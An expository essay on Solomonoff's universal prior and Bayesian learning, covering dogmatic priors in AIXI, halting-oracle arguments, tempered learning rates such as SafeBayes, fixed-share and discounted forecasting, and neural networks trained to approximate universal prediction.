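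One can also give up the claim to objectivity. Neth notes that the dilemma raises no new problem for subjective Bayesians, who already accept that a prior expresses substantive personal assumptions. Sterkenburg's view of approximation also suggests giving up the claim. He observes that for any computable method, one can choose a universal machine and a cut-off that make it count as an approximation of the universal prior. Even Laplace's rule qualifies if the chosen machine has emulated nothing else by the time the search stops. Advice to approximate the universal prior therefore excludes no computable method until someone specifies the machine and the kind of approximation.

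Neth's dilemma shows that a real agent cannot answer the charge that its prior is arbitrary by appealing to the convergence theorems for ideal agents, though the theorems themselves still hold.

### When the agent chooses what it observes

So far, the agent's expectations have not affected what it observes. If such an agent has a strange belief about step 1,000,001, it eventually reaches that step and corrects the belief, but an agent that acts may be able to avoid the observation that would correct it.

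Hutter's AIXI receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. It chooses its actions to maximise the expected average of its future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. Leike and Hutter show how a universal prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy, meaning any rule that an algorithm could use to choose actions. They start with an ordinary universal prior ξ over environments. They then define an environment ν that behaves as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the agent's first departure from it. The "dogmatic prior" is

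½ × ν + (ε/2) × ξ,

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. It is universal because ξ still has a positive share.

As long as the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, so the odds between them stay at 1 to ε, or 100 to 1 in favor of ν. If the agent departs from the policy, it expects zero reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from doing so.

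Suppose the policy is always to pull the left of two levers. The left lever pays 0.3 on average and the right one would pay 0.9, but the agent is about 99% sure that pulling the right lever would end all rewards forever, so it never tries it. After ten thousand pulls, the agent has learned a lot about the left lever, but its belief about the right one hasn't changed, because the results of those pulls would be the same whether or not that belief is true. Leike and Hutter give a similar example in which the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, it predicts only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

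The bounds for passive forecasting still hold here, but they limit only the error in forecasts of what the agent observes. The lever agent forecasts these observations very well. On every history in which it follows the policy, its prior gives the observations 0.505 times the probability that ξ gives them, so its total extra log loss is about one bit. It is wrong about what would happen if it acted differently, and no observation tests that belief. AIXI learns the true value of its own policy as it follows it, but it may never learn the value of the alternatives.

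Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem. For ε = 0.01, they bound the length of the translator that lets the dogmatic machine imitate the ordinary one at only seven bits. A constant this small would hardly matter in passive forecasting, but here it can make the agent lose most of its possible reward forever. They also construct a machine on which an agent with a lifetime of m steps considers all actions equally good. The shortest program on that machine has more than m bits, so this case is closer to the slow learner with 2^-1000 on "all ones". A longer lifetime could let an agent overcome that prior, but it wouldn't by itself help an agent with a dogmatic prior.

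One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior weight and acts for a while as if it were true. The lever agent would then sometimes act on ξ and could discover that the right lever gives more reward. Leike and Hutter discuss another method, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible on any reference machine. But it requires the agent to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If the right lever does end all rewards, an agent that tries it can't recover, and the agent can't find out whether it does by pulling the left lever.

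The problem is less serious where mistakes are reversible. Leike and Hutter cite a result that if an agent can always get from any state to any other, and looks further ahead as time passes, its behaviour approaches the best possible even without added exploration.

One proposal from an online discussion is a learning phase in which a human operator overrides the agent's choices to make it try things. This would fix the lever agent, because the operator could pull the right lever. It wouldn't help if the prior gave a large weight to a world exactly like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone destroys the sun. No operator would run that test, so the agent would still hold the belief after training.

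## What happens when no program generates the observations?

Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies only if a computable source generates the observation stream, and nobody knows whether the world meets this condition. Dai wrote in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* that an agent with a prior based on Turing machines "would not be able to realize that the prior is wrong". Commenters on the post kept returning to the example of a halting oracle, a box that correctly reports whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do this for all programs.

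Suppose we number the programs and write the box's answers as a stream, with 1 for "halts" and 0 for "never halts". No program prints this stream, so the universal prior M gives it probability zero, and conditioning can't change that. The agent will therefore never believe that the box is a halting oracle, however many hard problems it solves, whereas a person, according to the argument, would soon be convinced.

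### Matching every computable reasoner

The simplest reply is that M gives probability zero only to the endless stream. Every finite history has positive probability, so the agent always has a forecast. Its posterior weight goes to hypotheses that have agreed with the box so far. One of them runs each program for 10^(10^10) steps and answers "never halts" if the program is still running. This hypothesis has a short description, and nobody could wait long enough to see it give a wrong answer. But the agent still can't believe that the box solves the halting problem.

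Yudkowsky gives a stronger reply, that M is meant to match any computable forecaster and doesn't assume a computable world. Sterkenburg distinguishes reliability from optimality. A forecaster is universally reliable if its forecasts converge to the true probabilities whenever the source is computable. It is universally optimal if its total log loss exceeds that of any computable forecaster by at most a constant on every stream, whatever its source. Sterkenburg compares optimality with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which tried to show that induction succeeds wherever any method could, not that it always succeeds.

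The comparison includes people who believe in halting oracles. Suppose an engineer tests the box and comes to trust it, and a program of K bits could reproduce how she forms her forecasts. Her forecasts are then a hypothesis on Levin's list, so M's total log loss never exceeds hers by more than about K bits. Someone in the 2010 discussion objected that the agent could calculate what she would say and still think her mistaken. Another participant replied that the mixture averages in her forecasts of the box directly and gives them more weight as they succeed. The reply is right about forecasts. A program that reproduces an engineer might be enormous, but much shorter programs can also learn to predict that the box will be right.

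### Answers and checks

Suppose a check follows each of the box's answers. If the answer is "halts", we can confirm it by running the program until it stops. If the answer is "never halts", a long run can refute it but can't confirm it. No algorithm could complete every check, because it could then replace the box. So let a second, independently built box provide the checks. The stream then alternates between answers and checks, and each check repeats the answer before it.

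An agent might have two hypotheses, and under both the answers are tosses of a fair coin. Under "agreement", each check repeats the answer, while under "no connection", each check is another toss. The odds of agreement start at 1 to 1,024 and double with every matching pair.

| Matching pairs so far | Odds for agreement | Forecast that the next answer is "halts" | Forecast that the next check matches |
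|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.5 | 0.5005 |
| 5 | 1 to 32 | 0.5 | 0.515 |
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 32 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.985 |
| 20 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.9995 |

After twenty questions, this agent is almost certain that the next check will match, but it has learned nothing about the next answer. A better computable forecaster could predict many of the answers, since some programs obviously halt, but no computable forecaster could predict them all.

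An agent that uses M can also learn to rely on the box for other forecasts. Once an answer is in the history, a rule that looks it up and applies it to a later question is computable, so the rule is on Levin's list. A rival would have an advantage only if it consulted a box whose answers the agent never sees. Dai considered a similar case, in which a person augments themselves with uncomputable physics and so acquires an uncomputable prior.

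M predicts the answers surprisingly well. A program can contain a number n and a count of how many of the first n programs halt. It runs all n in parallel until that many have halted, marks the rest as never halting, and prints the answers. For a million programs, n takes at most about 29 bits to describe and the count about 20. So M's total log loss on a million answers is at most about 49 bits plus a constant, compared with a million bits for a forecast of 50% on every answer. This is possible because M is incomputable. Anyone who could compute its forecasts could predict nearly all the answers without the box.

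The log-loss bound doesn't guarantee that M will learn to forecast the checks. It limits the total loss on answers and checks together, so a lower loss than a coin's on the answers could offset extra loss on the checks. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that if M is normalised, the probability it gives to a matching check tends to 1, whatever the answers are. Without normalisation, this probability doesn't converge to 1 on some streams of repeated bits, because M keeps giving a substantial probability to the stream ending.

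The theorem covers any computable rule that, at each step, either forecasts the next bit or declines to, and is always right when it forecasts. It doesn't cover a rule that runs the next program and forecasts "halts" once the program stops, because if the program never stops, the rule runs forever without forecasting or declining. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for rules of this kind.

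M's total error is bounded on a computable stream, but *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) shows that it has no bound for some computable patterns inside uncomputable streams, although it may grow very slowly. Lattimore and colleagues had thought it might be bounded for patterns too. The sum of the squared errors is finite, so the errors still shrink to zero. This also supports the 2011 theorem, whose proof relied on a private communication of which Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version.

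Their limit on the squared errors grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern, and for a 100-bit program it is around 10^68, ignoring constants. They don't know whether the true figure is anywhere near this. For classification, where the stream lists objects followed by their labels, they prove a much lower limit of around 2 × 10^9, again ignoring constants, if the labelling program runs within a fixed time bound. Their example is telling black-and-white films from colour films, where the rule is simple but a realistic probability distribution over films might be very complex.

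### Can an agent forecast well without ever believing the truth?

After a thousand matching pairs, the engineer believes that the box is a halting oracle. The agent assigns zero probability to this, but its predictions for the next check are nearly the same as hers. It is hard to see what observation could show that she is right.

A participant in the 2010 discussion suggested an impostor that answers "halts" only if some formal system contains a proof, shorter than some enormous length, that the program halts. Another participant proposed testing it with a program that searches for such a proof about itself, runs forever if it finds one, and otherwise halts. If the formal system proves only truths, the program halts and no short enough proof exists, so the impostor gives the wrong answer. But the tester has to guess the impostor's formal system or a stronger one, and the search would take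 longer than the universe is likely to last. The engineer's preference for "oracle" over "impostor" therefore comes from her prior, just as the agent's zero probability comes from its own.

Dai is right that none of the agent's hypotheses correctly describes the box. Yudkowsky is also right that the agent's log loss can still exceed any computable reasoner's by only a bounded amount. The two claims are compatible because log loss measures forecasts of finite histories, and some computable hypotheses fit any given finite history as well as the true one does.

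Dai then looked for cases where the agent would do worse by some other measure. In one, an adversary who can calculate M always makes the next bit the one to which M gives the lower probability. If the agent has to guess each bit, it is wrong every time, while the rule "always guess 0" is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky replied that M's probabilities would approach 1/2, so its total log loss would exceed a fair coin's by only a finite amount. For example, if the coin has a weight of 2^-10 in M, M can give the true bit a probability of 0.4 or less at most 31 times. But the agent still makes more wrong guesses than "always guess 0", and the difference grows without limit.

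Dai's next example has no adversary. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number that a halting Turing machine with n states can produce, and it grows faster than any computable function. The stream consists of runs of 1s with lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, each followed by a 0. In every round, the player either takes a guaranteed prize of 2^-100 or bets that the next bit is 0, which pays 1 if correct. After the first few rounds, someone who knows how the stream works should always take the guaranteed prize.

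The agent bets on a 0 whenever it gives a 0 a probability above 2^-100. It does this at easily described places, such as when the current run is exactly twice as long as the previous one. Once the numbers are large, the 0 never comes at such a place, so the agent loses 2^-100 at least once in every run and its total shortfall grows without limit. The log-loss bound still holds, because giving a 0 a probability of 2^-99 when a 1 comes adds almost nothing to the log loss. A forecaster that never gave a 0 more than 2^-100 would lose at least 100 bits each time a 0 came.

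A critic objected that the person in this game starts out knowing how the stream was made. Dai answered that M was supposed to do as well as any computable agent, including one with special knowledge. The example refutes that claim for decisions, but not for forecasts measured by log loss. The example has no practical importance, because the stakes are tiny and no physical agent could reach the end of the run of length BB(8).

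### A coin with an uncomputable bias

An uncomputable source can be as simple as a biased coin. Programs can specify only countably many numbers, so almost every number between 0 and 1 is uncomputable. If the coin's bias is uncomputable, no hypothesis on Levin's list has exactly the right bias, and Solomonoff's bound on the total error doesn't apply.

The agent can still forecast the tosses well, because it doesn't need the exact bias. n tosses can distinguish two biases only if they differ by about 1/√n or more, so only about the first ½ log₂ n binary digits matter. A hypothesis that contains these digits forecasts almost as well as the true bias, but each digit roughly halves its prior weight, a penalty of about one bit. The total penalty is about 10 bits after a million tosses and about 20 after a trillion.

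The extra loss of Laplace's rule grows at the same rate, and M's extra loss exceeds it by at most a constant. If the digits of the bias have no pattern, M's extra loss can't be substantially smaller than this. It is smaller for some uncomputable biases whose digits have long predictable stretches, but it still grows without limit.

If the constant is 20 bits, M's expected extra loss after a million tosses is at most about 30 bits. Pinsker's inequality then limits the expected total squared error to about 10, which averages 0.00001 per toss and corresponds to a typical error of about 0.003. After a trillion tosses, the total may reach about 14, but the typical error falls to about 0.000004. So the forecasts keep improving even though the total squared error has no finite bound.

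### Would a stronger class of hypotheses help?

One could let every program on the list consult a halting oracle. The mixture of these stronger hypotheses gives positive weight to the hypothesis that the box is a halting oracle. Its total prediction error also has a finite bound for any coin whose bias a program could compute with the oracle's help.

An algorithm can approach M from below, but no algorithm can approach the stronger mixture, even in the limit. Abram Demski, who took part in the 2009 exchange with Dai, mentioned a prior by Jürgen Schmidhuber with the same drawback. Any computable approximation would itself be a computable forecaster, which M already matches to within a constant. Demski therefore concluded that a better prior could have extra desirable properties, such as explicitly recognising a halting oracle, but that a computable approximation of it could never strictly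 dominate Solomonoff's prior.

A larger class can still help Bayesian agents learn to predict one another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs one that is computable in the limit and makes this learning possible by giving the agents' policies positive prior probability under each other's priors.

Any such extension has the same problem. Programs that can consult a halting oracle have a halting problem of their own, which none of them can solve. A box that solved it would again get probability zero. Sterkenburg notes that diagonal arguments like Putnam's rule out a universal forecaster at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, a series of increasingly powerful kinds of computability.

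Dai's 2009 argument is more general and doesn't involve programs. Take any well-defined prior P over a list of objects. For each n, find the first object to which P gives a probability below 1 in 3^^^n, which is about 7.6 trillion for n = 2 and vastly larger for n = 3. Define a new prior P′ that gives the object found for each n probability 1/3^n, and scale down P's probabilities for all other objects so that the total is 1. For n = 2, P′ gives the object 1/9, while P gives it less than one in 7.6 trillion. The ratio of P′ to P grows without limit as n increases, so P doesn't dominate P′. Defining P′ takes a language at most one level richer than the one that defines P.

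A commenter replied in 2010 that this objection applies to every well-defined prior, so it can't be a reason to choose one over another. That is correct, but the objection still counts against the claim that some prior is universal without qualification. M is universal only relative to the hypotheses on Levin's list, and any replacement would be limited to its own list in the same way.

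## Can learning speed be a parameter separate from the prior?

When every hypothesis on an agent's list is wrong, ordinary updating can still make the agent very confident in one of them. Some statisticians therefore slow the updating down. They keep the prior weights but raise each likelihood to a power η (the Greek letter eta), so that after a history x the weight of a hypothesis h is proportional to

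w(h) × h(x)^η.

With η = 1, this is Bayes' rule. With η = 0, the history has no effect and the agent never learns. Statisticians call η the learning rate and call updating with η below 1 "tempered". The critic in the 2010 exchange was right that Bayes' rule has no speed setting, but η adds one.

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to "all ones" and a fair coin, and then sees ten 1s. The coin gives this history a probability of 1/1,024, so the odds in favour of "all ones" are 1,024^η.

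| η | Odds for "all ones" after ten 1s | Forecast of another 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 2 to 1 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 32 to 1 | 0.985 |
| 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.9995 |
| 2 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.9999995 |

The agents in all five rows have the same hypotheses, prior weights and history. An agent with η = 1/2 needs twenty 1s to reach the odds that an ordinary Bayesian reaches after ten.

### Why would anyone slow an agent down?

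Statisticians call a list of hypotheses misspecified if it doesn't contain the truth. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a small example. An agent considers only two biases for a coin, 0.2 and 0.8, with equal weight, but the coin is fair. The two hypotheses are equally bad, so the agent should stay undecided. But each surplus head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four. After 100 tosses, there is a 37% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by ten or more, which makes the odds for one hypothesis at least a million to one. The agent then gives the more common side a probability of 0.8. With η = 0.1, a surplus of ten heads gives odds of only 4 to 1 and a forecast of 0.68, which is closer to the correct 0.5.

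Their main experiment shows the same problem in linear regression, where an agent learns to predict a number Y from a set of input numbers. A simulated coin flip decided whether each data point was an easy one, with Y and all the inputs exactly zero, or one with random inputs and Y equal to a tenth of the sum of the first four, plus random noise. The agent's hypotheses used between 0 and 50 inputs, and all of them wrongly assumed that the noise had the same variance at every point, when half the points had no noise. But one hypothesis had the right formula for the average value of Y, so the agent could in principle have predicted well.

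Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs. Up to about 100 data points, the ordinary Bayesian agent had about three times the squared error of the best hypothesis and favoured formulas with far too many inputs. It eventually recovered, but took much longer when they allowed 100 inputs instead of 50.

They compared it with SafeBayes, a method that chooses η from the data. It tries a series of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order, averages the log losses of the individual hypotheses using their tempered weights at each step, and adds up these averages. It picks the η with the smallest total. This criterion penalises spreading weight over hypotheses that disagree. For example, biases of 0.2 and 0.8 with equal weights combine into a forecast of 0.5, which loses one bit per toss, but their separate losses on a fair coin average 1.32 bits.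 In the regression experiment, SafeBayes chose an η close to 0.4 on most runs and predicted far better than ordinary updating. When the noise really was the same everywhere, ordinary updating did very well and SafeBayes was slightly worse.

The experiment proves that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen" and say further study is needed to determine whether real data cause similar trouble.

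A learning rate is also useful when the forecasters on the agent's list don't give probabilities. In the aggregating algorithm, which Volodya Vovk introduced in 1990, a forecaster's weight shrinks by a factor of e^(−η × loss) after each prediction, and the user chooses how to measure the loss. If one weather forecaster is wrong by one degree and another by two, their squared errors are 1 and 4. With η = 0.1, the odds shift towards the first by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35. Measuring the same errors in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius would multiply both losses by 3.24, so η would have to be 3.24 times smaller to give the same weights. η converts units of loss into strength of evidence, and probability theory doesn't determine its value. If the loss is log loss with natural logarithms and η is 1, the rule is Bayes' rule.

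For some losses, the best guarantees that hold on every possible sequence require η to be as small as about 1/√n for n predictions. Grünwald and van Ommen see SafeBayes as a way to find a larger η when the data are less difficult than the worst case. They also cite Bissiri and colleagues, who argued in 2016 for updating with general losses based on a coherence requirement, which says that an agent should end up with the same weights whether it processes its data in one batch or several. Like ordinary updating, tempered updating meets this requirement for any η, because raising all the likelihoods to the same power doesn't change how they multiply.

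### The case for ordinary updating

The regression agent's forecasts were bad only when measured by squared error. Its log loss was lower than that of the best single hypothesis until about the hundredth data point. At the points where everything was zero, its complicated formulas predicted zero with great confidence, which lowered its log loss by more than its errors elsewhere raised it. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that someone interested only in log loss should use ordinary Bayesian updating. The agent also couldn't solve the problem by learning η in the usual Bayesian way, because the η that gives the data the highest probability is the one with the lowest log loss, and that was close to 1.

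The log-loss bound gives a more general reason to keep η = 1. Under ordinary updating, an agent's total log loss never exceeds that of a hypothesis h by more than log₂(1/w(h)) bits. For η between 0 and 1, the limit becomes

log₂(1/w(h)) / η.

To derive the bound, we use the fact that the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities for a symbol is at least as large as the result of raising each probability to the power η, averaging with the same weights, and raising that average to the power 1/η. Multiplying these smaller numbers along the stream gives (Σ w(h) × h(x)^η)^(1/η), which is at least w(h)^(1/η) × h(x). Taking logarithms gives the bound. For a hypothesis with weight 2^-100, the bound is 100 bits with η = 1, 200 bits with η = 1/2 and 1,000 bits with η = 0.1.

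With η above 1, no fixed limit on the agent's extra loss over its best hypothesis holds for every stream. Suppose an agent with the biases 0.2 and 0.8 and η = 2 sees heads and tails alternate. After each head, it gives another head a probability of 0.765, but the next toss is a tail. Its loss is 3.09 bits per pair of tosses, compared with 2.64 bits for each of its hypotheses, so the gap grows forever. With η = 1, the agent's loss is exactly the same as each hypothesis's, 2.64 bits per pair. For log loss, η = 1 is the fastest setting that has a guarantee on every stream, and it gives the smallest limit.

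The guarantee only compares the agent with the hypotheses on its list. Over 100 tosses of a fair coin, the ordinary Bayesian with the biases 0.2 and 0.8 loses about 125 bits on average. An agent with η = 0 always forecasts 0.5 and loses only 100. Slower updating can therefore help even with log loss if the list is bad enough. Here, though, adding the fair coin to the list would solve the problem completely with little extra loss. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that a better model is often the right solution. They developed SafeBayes for cases where the model is plainly wrong but still contains a good predictor.

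Tempered forecasts can also contradict each other. Suppose an agent spreads its weight evenly over all biases of a coin and uses η = 1/2. It gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss and, after one head, 0.6 on the second. Multiplying these gives 0.3 for two heads. But if the agent forecasts both tosses before the first, it averages the square of the bias over its prior and gets 1/3. Grünwald and van Ommen note that two-step forecasts generally differ from the product of the single-step forecasts unless η = 1.

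A bookmaker could exploit this. The agent would pay 1/3 for a ticket that pays 1 if both tosses land heads. It would also sell a ticket that pays 0.60 if the first toss lands heads, for 0.30. If the first toss lands tails, both tickets are worthless and the agent has lost 1/30. If it lands heads, the agent owes 0.60 on the ticket it sold, and the bookmaker buys back the other ticket at the agent's new price of 0.60, so the agent has again lost 1/30.

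The agent can avoid this loop by computing its two-step forecast as the product of the single-step forecasts it will actually make, which gives 0.3 from the start. But if it does this for strings of every length, the products define a complete prior over streams, and conditioning that prior in the ordinary way gives the same tempered forecasts.

### The stream prior behind a tempered learner

Any method that gives a forecast after every history defines a joint distribution over streams, by the chain rule. The method can use tempering or anything else, as long as the history determines the forecast.

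We can calculate this distribution exactly for the agent that puts equal weight on "all ones" and a fair coin. With η = 1/2, its forecasts for a run of 1s are 0.75, 0.793, 0.833, 0.869 and so on. Their product approaches 1/(2 + √2), or about 0.293.

| Stream | Probability with η = 1 | Probability with η = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with a 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Begins with exactly ten 1s, then a 0 | 0.00024 | 0.0047 |
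| 1s forever | 0.5 | 0.293 |

An ordinary Bayesian with the probabilities in the last column would make the same forecasts as the tempered agent after every history. That Bayesian gives less weight to endless 1s and 19 times as much to a run that breaks off after ten. It is reasonable for someone with these beliefs to become confident more slowly.

For a coin of unknown bias, tempering multiplies the counts of heads and tails by η, which has the same effect on single-step forecasts as dividing the prior's pseudo-counts by η. An agent that starts from Laplace's rule and uses η = 1/2 therefore makes the same forecasts as an ordinary Bayesian with the prior Beta(2,2), or Carnap's rule with λ = 4. After ten heads, both give another head a probability of 6/7. With η = 0.002, the agent's forecasts match those of the slow learner with the prior Beta(500,500). Grünwald and van Ommen find a similar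 match in one kind of regression, where tempering gives the same estimates of the coefficients as an ordinary update from a narrower prior, but not the same estimate of the noise.

The designer might reject the prior we get this way. In the earlier example of the agent with the biases 0.2 and 0.8, both hypotheses treat the order of the tosses as irrelevant, and ordinary updating gives the strings 110 and 101 the same probability of 0.08. With η = 1/2, the product of the forecasts is 0.096 for 110 and 0.1 for 101, so a designer who chose η = 1/2 just to be cautious has also made the agent behave as though order mattered.

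We also have to decide how to divide a stream prior into hypotheses before we can apply η to it, because different divisions can lead to different forecasts from the same η and history. For example, an agent whose only hypothesis is Laplace's rule has the same stream prior as one that spreads its weight evenly over all biases. If both use η = 1/2 and see one head, the first still gives a second head a probability of 0.667, because its single hypothesis always has all the weight. The second gives it 0.6.

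For the universal prior, we could take each infinite input to the reference machine as a hypothesis. Each input produces exactly one output, so the likelihood of any history is either 1 or 0. Raising that likelihood to a positive power η doesn't change it. η matters only if we group the inputs into hypotheses that assign probabilities between 0 and 1, such as the fair coin. So η is a separate parameter for an agent with a particular list of hypotheses, but the prior over streams already includes its effect on the forecasts.

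Even a foolish rule counts as conditioning on some prior, so the argument doesn't show that tempered updating is wise, or that anyone holds the beliefs in the resulting prior. The claim still isn't empty, because it rules out some agents. If an engineer changes η by hand while the agent is running, the agent may give two different forecasts after the same history, and no single stream prior can produce both. If the observation stream includes the value of η, or if a fixed rule sets η from the history as in SafeBayes, the history determines the forecast again and the argument applies.

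If the tempered learner is computable, its forecasts are also a hypothesis on Levin's list. If a 500-bit program can run it, including its value of η, then M's total log loss exceeds the learner's by at most about 500 bits on any stream. On some streams, the learner's loss exceeds M's by an amount that grows without limit. This happens, for example, when the agent with biases 0.2 and 0.8 watches a fair coin, unless its η is zero. An agent using M therefore has little to gain in total log loss from a separate learning rate. The same isn't true for every measure of success, as the regression experiment shows.

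### Switching and forgetting

Some forecasting methods have speed settings that look much more like beliefs about the world. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth designed the fixed-share method, published in 1998, for situations where the best hypothesis changes over time. After each update, it takes a fraction α of every hypothesis's weight and shares it among the others. This keeps any hypothesis's weight from becoming so small that it takes a very long time to recover.

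The hypotheses in the table are the magician's two coins, with biases of 0.9 and 0.1. An agent has seen 100 heads in a row when tails begin to appear.

| α | Forecast of heads after 100 heads | After 1 tail | After 2 tails | After 3 tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 0.891 | 0.819 | 0.498 | 0.186 |
| 0.1 | 0.811 | 0.481 | 0.239 | 0.195 |

Without sharing, the agent would need 100 tails to get back to even odds, but with α = 0.01 it needs only two. The agent with α = 0.1 adapts quickly, but its forecasts are worse during the long run of heads.

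With log loss and η = 1, these forecasts are exactly those of an ordinary Bayesian who believes that the magician swaps the coins before each toss with probability α. This Bayesian's hypotheses are schedules, such as "the first coin for 100 tosses, then the second". If α = 0.01, a schedule with ten swaps in 1,000 tosses has a prior probability of ½ × 0.01^10 × 0.99^989, so the agent loses at most 82 bits more than someone who knew the schedule in advance. If there are no swaps, it loses at most 15.5 bits more than someone who knew this and knew which coin was in use. An agent unsure about α can give half its weight to each of two values, and it then loses at most one bit more than if it had used only the better value.

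Context-tree weighting is a data-compression method that Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995. It predicts each bit from the few bits before it, keeping separate counts of what has followed each recent pattern. On the stream 101010…, it counts only 0s after each 1, so it soon predicts a 0 there with high probability. The number of earlier bits that matter is unknown, so the method averages over all possible sets of patterns up to a maximum length, giving more weight to smaller sets. Grünwald and van Ommen mention it as a successful compression method with a Bayesian interpretation.

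Old counts can make such a forecaster slow to adapt to a change. One remedy is to multiply all the counts by a number slightly below 1 before adding each new observation. For example, with a single pair of counts, the forecast probability of a 1 is the number of 1s plus 1/2, divided by the total plus 1. After 100 ones and then ten zeros, the probability of another 1 is 0.905 without discounting, and 0.36 if the counts are multiplied by 0.9 at each step.

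The discount also keeps the total count below 10, however long the stream is. On an endless run of 1s, the forecast therefore never rises above 0.955, and the agent loses at least 0.067 bits per symbol. Over a million symbols, this comes to about 67,000 bits, compared with about 11 without the discount. An agent that forgets at this rate always behaves as if the source might be about to change, however much evidence it has seen that the source is stable.

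Fixed-share and discounted context-tree weighting are computable if the hypotheses they combine and their numerical settings are computable, and their forecasts are then on Levin's list. M also includes versions with other switching and discount rates, and versions that learn the rate from the stream. Rates such as 0.01 or 0.9 have short descriptions, so an agent using M loses only a few extra bits by not knowing the rate in advance.

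### Two speeds in a trained network

Neural networks have two learning speeds. A network calculates its forecasts using a large set of adjustable numbers, also called weights, which are not the weights of hypotheses. Training changes these numbers in small steps to reduce the network's log loss on example sequences. An engineer sets the step size, which in machine learning is also called the learning rate. After training, the network's forecasts still improve as it reads a new sequence, even if these numbers stay fixed. This is called in-context learning, and its speed has a different source.

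Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks on sequences generated by universal Turing machines, hoping the networks would learn to imitate Solomonoff's forecasts. They concluded that such data can teach networks universal prediction strategies. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) describes their method as limiting the length and running time of the machines' programs, with the idea of relaxing the limits as networks and datasets grow.

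Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, explain why this could work. Each training sequence comes from a source chosen at random, such as a program or a coin. The forecaster with the lowest average log loss over such sequences is the Bayesian mixture of the sources, weighted by how often each occurs in training. A network that reaches this minimum therefore forecasts as that mixture would, so the training distribution acts as its prior.

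For example, suppose the training sequences are tosses of coins whose biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1. After ten heads in a new sequence, an ideally trained network gives another head a probability of 0.917. If the biases in training follow the Beta(500,500) distribution instead, it gives 0.505. The engineer could use the same step size in both cases. A different step size might change how long training takes or whether it gets close to the minimum, but not where the minimum is.

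A user can also change the network's forecasts without any training by giving it invented observations to read first. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a prompt that sets the network's counts to 70 heads and 30 tails, to prepare it for a coin with a bias of 0.7. The invented tosses work like pseudo-counts, so an ideal network trained on the evenly spread biases starts with a forecast of 0.696 instead of 0.5. But no prompt can make an ideal network settle on a source that never occurs in training, for the same reason that no history can raise a prior weight of zero. Further training can, because it changes the prior.

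If the network keeps training on the stream it is forecasting, its step size affects how fast it adapts. But once its starting weights and training procedure, including the step size, are fixed, the history determines every forecast. The step size is therefore part of a stream prior in the same way as the discount on old counts.

Real networks only approximate the ideal. Genewein and colleagues report that trained networks have matched exact Bayesian forecasts on some non-trivial sources, but they cite a study by Falck and colleagues that found systematic deviations in large language models. The study tested whether the current forecast equals the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by the probabilities the agent gives them, as it must for any Bayesian who treats the order of observations as irrelevant. Under Laplace's rule, for example, the first forecast is 1/2 and the next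 is 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, so the average is still 1/2. The tempered agent with biases 0.2 and 0.8 and η = 1/2 fails this test. After one head, it forecasts 0.6, but its next forecast will be 0.68 or 0.5, and their weighted average is 0.608. A network that fails the test may still be conditioning on some stream prior, but not on one that ignores order.

A network whose average log loss is only slightly above the minimum can still learn extremely slowly in rare situations. Li and Teng prove this with a simple construction. They take a beginning of a stream to which the ideal mixture gives a probability of one in a million, and suppose that some source always produces it. They then change the network so that, after this beginning, it forecasts 50% for each of the next 10,000 bits along that source's stream. This adds at most 0.01 bits to its average log loss, because the beginning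 is rare. But on a stream from that source, the network learns nothing for 10,000 steps, even if the ideal mixture would already forecast almost perfectly.

Averaged over the training distribution, an extra log loss of 0.01 bits can add at most 0.007 to the total squared error. For a single source with a weight of w in training, Li and Teng show that the limit on the total squared error is proportional to

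log₂(1/w) + g/w,

where g is the network's extra log loss. The first term is the familiar bound for an ideal Bayesian, and the second comes from the imperfect training. The theorems describe what could happen to a network with a given g, so they don't show that actual training produces such failures. Li and Teng also say that they used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, which they then checked and revised.

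The second term also makes the choice of reference machine matter more. For two ideal learners whose machines differ by c bits, the extra log loss is at most c bits. If a network trained on programs for one machine forecasts streams typical of the other, the limit on its average extra squared error includes a term proportional to 4^c × g. With c = 10, the factor 4^c is about a million.

Li and Teng's remedy for rare sources is to include more of them in the training data. If a family of sources goes from one in a million training sequences to one in a hundred and the network still reaches g = 0.01, the term g/w falls from 10,000 to 1. The network then adapts faster to these sources, even if the step size stays the same, because training has given it a different prior.
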